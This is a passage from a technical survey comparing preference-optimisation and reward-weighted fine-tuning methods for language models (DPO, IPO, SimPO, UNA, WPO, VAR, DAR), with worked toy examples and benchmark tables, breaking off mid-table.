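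The original DPO experiments involved little tuning of β, so they may understate how well DPO can perform. They may also understate PPO, which outperformed DPO in later experiments with careful tuning. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. The dialogue test is weak evidence about PPO because the public PPO model did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues recommend DPO when the policy can represent the underlying preferences well, and an explicit reward model when data are scarce or the preference model may be wrong.

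### IPO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the margin a stopping point. It starts from a different objective, described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024): maximise the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues, can come to dominate the KL term. On labelled pairs, the IPO objective leads to a squared loss,

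L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the difference between the two log-ratios, so βh is DPO's margin. Once h passes 1/(2β), the gradient changes sign and pulls the policy back towards the reference. With the single label in the toy case and β = 1, training stops at h = 0.5. The odds of C against A have then risen from 0.17 to 0.27, and DPO would push them up without limit.

The drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this amplifies the signal from pairs with a weak preference and damps it for pairs with a clear one. Labeling each pair several times reduces the problem because conflicting labels lower the average target. If the labels matched the true proportions and each pair were taken separately, the target would be 0.38 for C over A and 0.23 for B over A. Preference datasets with one label per pair don't get that benefit.

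Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference altogether. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, and the preferred response has to win by at least γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens. Averaging matters because total log-probability falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the total is −5.4 for 24 tokens and −10.7 for 48, but the average is −0.22 for both.

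The reason for the change is that a DPO margin can be positive while the policy still favours the worse answer. After one step in the table, C has the higher implicit reward, but the policy still produces A more than twice as often as C. SimPO treats this as an error. If each toy response is a single token, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, SimPO's initial gradient weight is 0.91, compared with 0.50 for DPO, because A starts out six times as likely as C.

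*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. *SimPO* (2024) notes in a footnote that DPO could save as much memory by computing the reference model's probabilities in a separate pass, though standard implementations do not.

The guide also warns that a policy without an anchor has more freedom to drift or collapse, though it says γ and the length normalisation give some protection. But γ only widens the required gap, so it is a weak substitute for a penalty on how far the policy moves. Zhou and colleagues report benchmark results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in which SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% against GPT-4-turbo, compared with 20.6% for DPO. This 0.9-point lead is small, given that DPO's results had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across random seeds.

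### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The margin can widen even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. In the last row of the table, C has dropped from 0.1 to 0.034 even though the only label marks it as preferred.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and show that it can occur with one prompt and one-token answers. They fine-tuned small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on a single preference pair. When "No" was the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In some cases the shift was harmless because the probability moved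 to a different spelling of the same word. IPO produced similar results.

Their explanation is that words share parameters. Suppose one number inside the model measures agreement, and the model multiplies it by 1 to score "Yes", by −1 for "No" and by −2 for "Never". Raising the number by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens in favour of "No", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains most. In a real model other parameters change too, and the effect is strongest when the two responses have similar internal representations.

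The most worrying result is that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse them less often. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response to an unsafe request was a refusal. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. They identified the pairs responsible with a score based on how similar the two responses were, and removing those pairs prevented the drop.

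### The supervised term as pessimism

A common remedy is to add ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives this term a theoretical basis. Its objective pits the policy against a hostile reward model:

max over π, min over r:  η E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β KL(π || π_ref) ] + L_D(r)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed baseline policy, L_D(r) is the reward model's usual loss on the labels, and η sets how strongly the reward is chosen to disfavor the policy. The reward can give the policy low scores wherever the labels allow it, so responses that the data barely cover cannot get misleadingly high scores.

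This becomes a simple loss if the maximum and minimum can change places, which requires some conditions. For a given r, the best policy achieves E[r] − β KL = β log Z(x). The baseline's reward is β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other cancels Z(x) again and leaves, apart from a constant,

L_DPO − ηβ E[ log π_θ(y′|x) ]

If the baseline's responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, the second term is SFT on those responses. In the toy case with ηβ = 0.1, this term adds 0.11 to the loss of π* and 0.34 to the loss of the policy that mostly answers B, so the loss now distinguishes the two policies. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, however, adding an SFT term worked less well than removing the pairs with similar responses.

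### UNA: fitting scores

UNA, short for unified alignment, brings back an explicit reward. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, train the implicit reward to match any score for a response, whether it comes from a person, a reward model or a thumbs-up button. For numerical scores the loss is

L_UNA = ( β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) )²

When trained on preference pairs, UNA reduces to DPO. When trained on scores, it gives each response its own target, so the loss changes even when the probabilities of both responses fall together. UNA can also train on new samples from the policy, scored by a reward model.

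Z(x) no longer cancels when the loss fits one response at a time. UNA sets it to 1, which is correct only if the scores already include the right shift for each prompt. The toy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lack this shift, so fitting them at β = 1 over samples from the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.21, instead of the optimal 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Wang and colleagues rescale the scores before training, but applying the same rescaling to every prompt cannot supply a shift that differs between prompts.

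The results are still good. Using human ratings, UNA raised Mistral 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 42.6 to 55.1, while DPO raised it to 44.8. On an instruction-following test, UNA raised the score from 23.2 to 37.3, and DPO raised it to 26.3. Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller, and UNA scored below DPO on difficult maths problems with two of the four models. UNA's learning rate was six times DPO's, although the researchers tuned the settings for each method.

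In the online comparison with PPO, most differences were under a point, and 20,000 steps on eight A100 processors took 6.5 hours instead of 8.

### WPO and online DPO

Much preference data comes from other models, so a policy may learn to rank responses that it is unlikely to write. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) gives such pairs less influence. Zhou and colleagues imagine sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping only those that the dataset has labelled. Each pair would then appear in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x), so WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on those probabilities, with no gradient flowing through the weight. It averages over tokens so that the weights of long responses don't vanish, and corrects for how confident the policy is at each token.

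In the toy case, B over A would start with three times the weight of C over A, because the reference policy produces B three times as often as C. This weighting imitates sampling, including its drawback that a rare good answer gets little weight.

Trained on 63,000 pairs from other models, Mistral 7B had a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo of 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 28.2% and 33.8%. New data helped Mistral far more than switching from DPO to WPO. When Zhou and colleagues built pairs from Mistral's own responses and some from GPT-4-turbo, the win rate reached 37.9% with DPO and 42.0% with WPO. GPT-4-turbo also labelled these pairs, so the improvement does not come only from training the model on its own responses.

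Online DPO samples its preference pairs from the current policy during training. In online AI feedback (OAIF), the policy writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step before writing more. *AlphaDPO* (2024) notes that the judge can be any language model, including one stronger than the policy.

Labelling pairs sampled from the current policy is the main remedy for falling probabilities. If the toy policy drifted to answering B 94% of the time, about 12% of its sampled pairs would compare B with A or C. Labellers would prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons between the two, and training would start to move probability back to C. Training on an offline dataset that compares only A and C can never make that correction.

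But the reply is incomplete. Razin and colleagues' analysis also covers pairs that the model itself wrote, and two such responses may well be similar enough to cause displacement. The damage shows up in samples only once the policy gives bad responses often enough. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) objects that OAIF reuses losses designed for fixed datasets without adapting them to online training. Online DPO also brings back the sampling and the judge that DPO removed, and in Xu and colleagues' tests its iterative form still trailed PPO on dialogue and programming.

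## Offline reward-weighted fine-tuning

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset in which responses with higher scores get more weight in the loss. It learns from single scored responses, so it doesn't need the labelled pairs that DPO uses. Unlike DPO, it uses a reward model, but that model can score the whole dataset before training starts, and the policy never has to generate new responses.

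### The loss and its weights

The method minimises the forward KL divergence KL(π* || π_θ), which amounts to maximising the average of log π_θ(y|x) over responses from the optimal policy π*. Nobody can sample those responses directly, but π* equals π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, so the same average can run over responses from the reference policy instead:

L = −E[ w(x, y) log π_θ(y|x) ], with y sampled from π_ref

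w(x, y) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In the toy case at β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. A hundred samples from the reference would contain about 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives 28, 38 and 34, which are the probabilities of π* in per cent.

Training on the reference's own responses, with weights controlled by β, keeps the policy near the reference without a separate penalty in the loss. As β grows, all the weights approach 1 and the best policy approaches the reference.

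When a dataset holds many prompts, dividing by Z(x) keeps those with high rewards from dominating training. Suppose the responses to a second prompt score 10, 11 and 12. Without Z(x), their weights would be about 22,000 times those of the first prompt's responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the average weight 1 for both prompts. For a single prompt, Z(x) divides every weight by the same number, so it does not affect which policy is best.

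### From robot arms to language models

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed reward-weighted regression for robot arms. They wanted smooth improvement because random search can produce commands that are unsuitable for a real robot. Their algorithm gives each motor command a positive weight that falls exponentially with its cost, fits the policy to the weighted commands by regression, and repeats. It also learns the steepness of the exponential, which corresponds to 1/β. Learning the steepness made the algorithm four times faster in a one-dimensional example. On a simulated arm, the learned commands almost matched the known optimum with three joints but were less close to it with seven.

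*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) puts the advantage in the exponent instead of the reward. The weights are exp((R − V)/β), where R is the total reward that follows an action and V is the expected value of R. The derivation maximises improvement over the policy that collected the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from that policy, and ends with the same forward-KL step. The method then omits Z, but subtracting V partly makes up for this, because a prompt whose responses all score highly also has a high V and so can't dominate the others. With V = 0.5 in the toy case, the weights are 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48, each 1.31 times the exact value.

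Subtracting V made a large difference in Peng and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks. On a task with a four-legged robot, reward-weighted regression scored 181, PPO 1,161 and advantage-weighted regression 5,067, averaged over five training runs. Performance was also clearly worse when they removed V and changed nothing else. They capped the weights because an occasional very large one could make the gradients explode. When they trained on fixed datasets, their policies matched or outperformed the ones that had produced the data, while PPO did poorly.

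Some methods for language models use the raw reward as the weight, without an exponential. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, justify this with a lower bound. If rewards are non-negative and π_0 is the policy that wrote the data, then

E_π[ r ] ≥ E_π0[ r log π ] + constant

The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is π/π_0, and it is exact only when the two policies are equal. In the toy case, maximising the bound gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. That policy earns an average reward of 1.4, while the bound guarantees only 0.99. Always answering C would earn 2, but the bound would fall to minus infinity because B has a positive reward and would have zero probability. The loose bound therefore limits how far the policy moves from π_0, but it has no coefficient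 for adjusting the strength of that limit.

With raw rewards, adding a constant to every score also changes the result, even though that constant is arbitrary under the Bradley-Terry model. With scores of 10, 11 and 12, the same method gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11, hardly different from the reference. Exponential weights avoid the problem because the constant multiplies the weights and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

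Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to ask clarifying questions, using 500 simulated conversations for each dataset. They report large gains over DPO and over fine-tuning on the best conversations. They argue that both methods reduce the reward to a threshold and discard the rest. They did not run PPO or GRPO. They also tested standardised rewards, which removes the dependence on the starting point but makes some weights negative, and the lower bound no longer holds.

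Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, start from the policy gradient instead. Their method, A-LoL, treats a whole response as one action and multiplies its log-probability gradient by the advantage and by the ratio π_θ/π_ref, clipped between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. They compute the advantage with a small value network on top of the frozen reference model. They discard every response with a negative advantage, on the grounds that such responses may not help the policy improve on the reference.

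A-LoL trains toward a different policy from π*. In the toy case, it discards A and trains on B and C, whose advantages are 0.5 and 1.5. If training continued to convergence on samples from the reference, B and C would each have a probability of 0.5 and A would have zero, whereas π* at β = 1 keeps A at 0.28. (Baheti and colleagues also sample high-advantage responses more often, which would favour C further.) The clip does not prevent this outcome because, unlike PPO's clip, it only limits the multiplier, so a clipped response still updates the policy.

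A-LoL achieved about as much reward as DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter model, and its results varied less between random seeds. Human judges also rated its answers more helpful and safer than those of the other methods.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

If the toy dataset contained only A and B, weighted fine-tuning at β = 1 would move towards probabilities of 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B. C's probability would fall towards zero because no term in the loss raises it, even though the reward model scores C highest. PPO avoids this by sampling new responses during training. The limitation also offers some protection, because fine-tuning can't reinforce a response that the reward model overrates if that response never appears in the data.

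Larger datasets only partly solve the problem. A response that the reference policy generates once in a thousand attempts is missing from a set of eight samples 99% of the time. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the toy case, a hundred reference samples are equivalent to about 56 unweighted ones at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.5. Direct Advantage Regression eases both problems by sampling again from the updated policy.

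The derivation also assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses. If another model, μ, wrote them, the best policy becomes μ exp(r/β)/Z, and training pulls the policy towards μ instead of towards its starting point. Baheti and colleagues make the assumption more plausible by first fine-tuning the reference on the same dataset. If a team trains a pretrained model directly on other models' answers, the objective does much less to keep the model close to its starting point.

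### VAR

In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the forward-KL loss to language models and call the method variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR). They estimate Z(x) from the other examples in the training batch. For a batch of B prompt-response pairs (x_i, y_i), the algorithm works as follows.

1. The reference model computes the probability of all B responses given prompt x_i, including the responses that answer other prompts.
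2. The reward model scores all B responses as answers to x_i.
3. The estimate of the partition function is Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j exp( r(x_i, y_j)/β ) π_ref(y_j|x_i).
4. The policy takes a gradient step on the loss −(1/B) Σ_i ( exp( r(x_i, y_i)/β ) / Ẑ(x_i) ) log π_θ(y_i|x_i).

Du and colleagues use B = 8, so each batch needs 64 reward scores. They fix the batches in advance and compute these scores before training. VAR has no value model, sampling or clipping, and its weights are always positive, which Du and colleagues consider important for stability.

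They also argue that A-LoL barely separates responses with similar rewards. If two responses score 100 and 99, weights proportional to the rewards split the probability almost equally, while exponential weights at β = 1 split it 73 to 27. But this example uses raw rewards, whereas A-LoL first subtracts the expected value. If that value were 98.5, the advantages would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the split would be 75 to 25.

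### VAR against DPO

For the main comparison, Du and colleagues trained ten Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter common errors in reward models, such as a bias toward long answers. They had first considered training on Anthropic's dialogue data, but the reward models for it often scored the rejected response above the preferred one. They kept 8,200 conversations from that data for testing.

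OffsetBiasRM, a reward model trained on the same dataset, supplied the weights for VAR and also scored the finished models. DPO learned from the preference labels without using these scores. The comparison therefore favours VAR, and some of its lead may come more from fitting OffsetBiasRM's scoring than from giving better answers.

| Model | Pretrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
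|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 4-bit | 37.3 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons across ten models. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns are the fairer test, since DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning. Without the 32-billion-parameter model, VAR's average lead is 6.2 points when training starts from a pretrained model and 3.9 points after supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter result is hard to interpret because DPO left the model worse than before training.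 Du and colleagues lacked the hardware to train that model at full precision. Their error estimates come from three evaluation seeds, so the estimates don't measure the variation between training runs.

GPT-4o, judging independently of OffsetBiasRM, compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set, using 99 prompts from each of four categories. Starting from Llama models that Meta had already trained on preferences, VAR won 61.5% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters, 73.6% at 3 billion and 71.1% at 8 billion, averaged over the categories. DPO won 29.2%, 66.4% and 49.4% at the same sizes. On harmlessness, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with DPO, at 76.1% against 63.3%. VAR also mostly did better on models that started from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, but the two methods were about level on Llama 2 13B and DPO was slightly ahead on Qwen2.5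 14B.

Longer answers don't explain VAR's scores. When training started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, VAR left answer length about the same, while DPO roughly doubled it. DPO's answers were also longer than VAR's when training started from the pretrained model. OffsetBiasRM still seems to reward length despite its design. In one example from Du and colleagues, a user asks how to look up a car's fuel capacity. VAR's answer suggests the owner's manual or the manufacturer and scores 31.7. DPO's answer drifts off topic to national limits on storing liquefied gas and scores 60.8. One example can't show how often such errors occur, but when they are this large, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of better quality.

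VAR also had better training curves than DPO. On held-out OffsetBias prompts, the average reward of three Llama models rose gradually and levelled off with VAR, while with DPO it fluctuated more and tended to fall from early in training. But Du and colleagues used the same learning rates for both methods, and a rate that suits one loss may be too high for another.

### Other tests, and where VAR loses

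In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 rated the answers. They trained VAR and A-LoL on the highest-rated answer to each of 10,000 prompts, and DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated answers to the same prompts.

| Model and method | General knowledge | School maths | Coding | Hard reasoning | Average |
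|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 37.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 32.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 39.1 | 20.9 |
| A-LoL | 35.8 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 38.2 | 22.7 |
| VAR | 38.6 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 37.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 67.1 | 86.1 | 64.6 | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 74.5 | 33.5 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| A-LoL | 68.6 | 65.0 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| VAR | 69.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.4 |

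VAR had the best average for both models, but on Llama 2 it came last of the three methods in hard reasoning. All three methods made Qwen worse at maths. VAR's 6-point lead over A-LoL on Qwen comes almost entirely from maths and coding, where A-LoL did worse than the pretrained model. These benchmarks measure how well a model keeps or shows its abilities more than how well it follows preferences. On the chat benchmarks, DPO had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.7% against 8.3%), but VAR won more often on Arena-Hard (10.8% against 8.6%).

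VAR earned a lower average reward than GRPO on Qwen2.5 3B (67.3 to 68.2) and a higher one on Llama 3.2 3B (61.5 to 60.3), and it trained in about a quarter of the time or less. The Qwen result is more informative because the GRPO run on Llama was probably weak. That run needed supervised fine-tuning first to train stably, yet it ended far below the 69.0 that DPO reached after supervised fine-tuning.

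### What the estimate of Z computes

The formula for Ẑ has a problem that Du and colleagues do not discuss. The argument below relies only on the formula as they print it.

Z(x) can be written as the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy, or as the sum of π_ref exp(r/β) over all possible responses. VAR's formula mixes the two by multiplying by π_ref and then averaging over a few samples. Du and colleagues justify it by assuming that the batch's responses spread evenly over all possible responses. Ẑ would then be too small by a constant factor, which would not matter. But the other responses in the batch answer other prompts, and the reference policy would almost never write them in reply to x_i.

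Suppose every response has 24 tokens, and the reference gives each token an average probability of 0.5 when the response answers its own prompt and 0.1 when it doesn't. The whole response is then about 6 × 10^16 times more likely after its own prompt. To contribute equally to Ẑ, a response to another prompt would need a reward about 39β higher. In practice the response's own term dominates the sum:

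Ẑ(x_i) ≈ (1/B) exp( r(x_i, y_i)/β ) π_ref(y_i|x_i)

Dividing exp(r/β) by this estimate cancels the reward and leaves a weight of about B/π_ref(y_i|x_i). The toy case illustrates this with B = 8, assuming that each response's own term makes up the whole estimate and that the data come from the reference policy.

| Response | Reward | Correct weight | Weight from the dominated estimate | π* | Resulting policy |
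|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.46 | 13.3 | 0.279 | 0.333 |
| B | 1 | 1.26 | 26.7 | 0.379 | 0.333 |
| C | 2 | 3.43 | 80.0 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

The policy would learn to give all three responses equally often, regardless of their rewards. In a real model, the weights would also be enormous and depend heavily on length. At a probability of 0.5 per token, ten extra tokens multiply the weight by about 1,000, so the longest response in a batch would largely determine the update.

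VAR's training curves are smooth and its answers did not grow longer, so the software probably computes something milder, perhaps the average probability per token. In the 24-token example with equal rewards, a response's own term would then make up 42% of the sum for B = 8, and some of the reward signal would remain. The paper and its appendix don't specify which probability the software uses. Even the milder version would not estimate Z.

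Du and colleagues' evidence for the estimate doesn't settle the question. They show that its variance falls sharply as B grows from 2 to 8. But an estimate dominated by one term is just that term divided by B, so its variance would fall sixteenfold over that range even if the estimate remained wrong. They also compared benchmark results for different ways of estimating Z. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 67.5 for B = 2, 68.3 for B = 4, 68.4 for B = 8, and 68.3 with separate samples from the reference model for each prompt. Du and colleagues conclude that the lower-compute estimate is good enough, but the scores would also be similar if the weights hardly mattered.

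The weights could have only a limited effect in that experiment because the data held one response per prompt, already chosen for its high rating. A weight could favour one prompt over another, but not a better answer over a worse one to the same prompt. Fine-tuning on highly rated answers may by itself explain a good part of the improvement. The reward and benchmark tables don't include plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so we cannot tell how much VAR's weights contribute.

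### Weights from the model's own confidence

Other recent methods also weight the fine-tuning loss, but base the weight on the model's own behaviour instead of a score for the response. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains on correct worked solutions to maths questions. Before each update, the model tries each question twice, and a program checks its answers. The weight on the worked solution is 1 minus the share of correct attempts, so it is 0 if both attempts are correct and 1 if neither is.

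This weight measures how much the model still has to learn about a question. It can't separate a good response from a bad one, because the method treats every worked solution as correct. The method also has no β or other term that ties the policy to a reference. Even so, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 57.4% of the problems in a maths benchmark after training with the weights, compared with 52.2% after plain fine-tuning and 56.4% before training. GRPO reached 59.4%, with eight attempts per question instead of two.

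*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents *PEAR*, which weights individual tokens by likelihood ratios and aims to give later reinforcement learning a better starting point. Its weights, too, come from probabilities rather than a reward. The same would be true of VAR if each response's own term dominated Ẑ, because its weights would then be approximately B/π_ref(y|x), which depends only on the response's probability under the reference model.

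## Online weighted fine-tuning with two KL penalties

Weighted fine-tuning can also run online, with the policy writing new responses in every round. Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), by He and colleagues, works this way and builds both of PPO's restraints into the weight on each response. One factor in the weight grows with the response's advantage, and the other shrinks as training makes the response more likely than it was under the starting model. An earlier paper from the same team, *Direct Advantage Regression*, describes almost the same algorithm under the same abbreviation and includes some comparisons that the later paper leaves out.

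### The overlap claim and the Dual-PPO test

He and colleagues argue that PPO's two restraints confine the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the starting model, π_0, and one around the current policy, π_t. As training moves π_t away from π_0, the overlap shrinks. A policy with a higher reward may then lie outside it, even if a stable update could reach that policy. They propose combining both restraints in one objective, where a coefficient can trade one off against the other.

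The argument applies better to a single update than to a whole training run. The region around π_t moves after every batch, and the KL penalty sets no hard limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the ideal case, PPO converges to the ordinary optimum, π_0 exp(r/β)/Z(x), which does not depend on the clip. The overlap can slow PPO down, but a smaller β would still take it further from π_0.

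To test the claim, He and colleagues added a second KL penalty to PPO's reward, which became

r(x, y) − β ( α log( π_θ(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) + (1 − α) log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) )

β is the total strength of the two penalties, and α is the share assigned to the starting-model penalty. Dual-PPO and Dual-PPO-Clip both use this reward, but only Dual-PPO-Clip keeps the clip. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored the responses from 1 to 10 during training and judged 1,000 test responses afterwards. The first two rows of the table show the published coefficients multiplied out.

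| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient for distance from π_0 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Penalty coefficient for distance from π_t | none | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Clip | yes | no | yes |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Wins against the starting model | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
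| Wins against PPO | – | 58.5% | 60.4% |

Both variants beat PPO, but besides the second penalty they also had a much weaker penalty on distance from π_0, a learning rate three times as high and fewer passes over each batch. Dual-PPO-Clip did best even though its second penalty was close to zero, which makes it nearly ordinary PPO with different settings. The researchers tried penalty coefficients as low as 0.01 for PPO and settled on 0.03, so a weaker penalty alone may not explain the gap. The judge also supplied the training scores, so the test is better evidence of how well each method raised those scores than of quality by an independent standard.

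The second penalty has an effect only if the software recomputes it between gradient steps. Standard PPO computes rewards once, right after sampling, when π_θ still equals π_t and the second logarithm is zero. The software probably does recompute it, because a version with the two policies swapped inside the second KL divergence consistently ended with lower rewards. If the software had computed the term only at the start, it would have been zero in both versions.

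### The dual-KL objective

DAR starts from the same two penalties. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ A(x, y) ] − β ( α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) )

where A is the advantage, measured against the average reward under π_t. Written out, the two divergences share the term log π:

α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) = Σ_y π(y|x) ( log π(y|x) − α log π_0(y|x) − (1 − α) log π_t(y|x) )

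The last two terms are the negative logarithm of π_0^α π_t^(1−α). Dividing this product by its sum over all responses, C(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

π_mix(y|x) = π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) / C(x)

The combined penalty is then KL(π || π_mix) − log C(x). Because C(x) does not depend on π, two penalties with fixed shares are equivalent to one penalty with a moving reference, which lies between the starting model and the current policy. In the toy case, if the first round raises C's probability from 0.1 to 0.343 and α = 0.5, the mixed reference for the next round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20.

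The algebra that gave the optimum of the ordinary objective now applies with π_mix in place of π_ref:

π*(y|x) = π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp( A(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

DAR fits the policy to π* by minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(π* || π_θ), as other weighted fine-tuning methods do. The samples come from π_t, so each response needs a weight of π*/π_t. Leaving out Z(x), this gives the loss

L_DAR = −E[ ( π_0(y|x)/π_t(y|x) )^α exp( A(x, y)/β ) log π_θ(y|x) ], with y sampled from π_t

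He and colleagues call the first factor the regularization weight and the second the advantage weight. When α = 0, the first factor is always 1 and the loss is the same as in advantage-weighted regression.

The table shows the calculation for the second round of the toy case, with α = 0.5 and β = 1. The average reward under π_t is now 1.06.

| Response | π_0 | π_t | Regularization weight | Advantage weight | Product | Next policy |
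|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.279 | 1.47 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.152 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.340 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.343 | 0.54 | 2.55 | 1.38 | 0.508 |

C still has the largest weight, but the regularization weight nearly halves it because C is already 3.4 times as likely as it was at the start. The regularization weight also restores some of A's weight, because A is now less likely than it was at the start.

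### The algorithm

Each round of DAR has five steps.

1. The current policy writes K responses to each prompt in a batch. He and colleagues use K = 4.
2. A reward model or an AI judge scores them. The advantage of a response is its score minus the average score of the K responses.
3. The software standardises the advantages, dividing them by their standard deviation across the batch. It also subtracts the batch average, but this is already zero because each group's advantages add up to zero.
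4. It computes the product of the two weights for each response and replaces any product above 20 with 20.
5. The policy takes gradient steps on the weighted log-probabilities (four per batch in the main experiments), and the updated policy writes the next batch.

DAR needs the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model and a way to score responses, but no value model. He et al. built it by adapting a standard open-source DPO trainer. As in offline weighted fine-tuning, every weight is positive, but DAR keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. He et al. list this as a limitation because the method cannot run on a fixed dataset alone.

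### The main results

In the main experiment, Qwen2-7B learned three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), giving helpful answers and giving harmless answers. The researchers first fine-tuned it on each task and used the result as π_0. They then trained the policy using only the prompts from each dataset, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct judging its new responses. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained policy's answers with those of π_0 on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives each method's win rate at its best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

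| Method | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 81.3% ± 0.9 | 77.9% ± 0.9 | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% ± 1.5 | 88.9% ± 0.4 | 83.6% ± 0.7 | 83.6% |
| Online SLiC | 78.3% ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 0.9 | 84.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% ± 0.9 | 80.6% ± 0.9 | 82.9% ± 0.6 | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% ± 0.4 | 88.0% ± 0.4 | 85.0% ± 1.0 | 83.5% |
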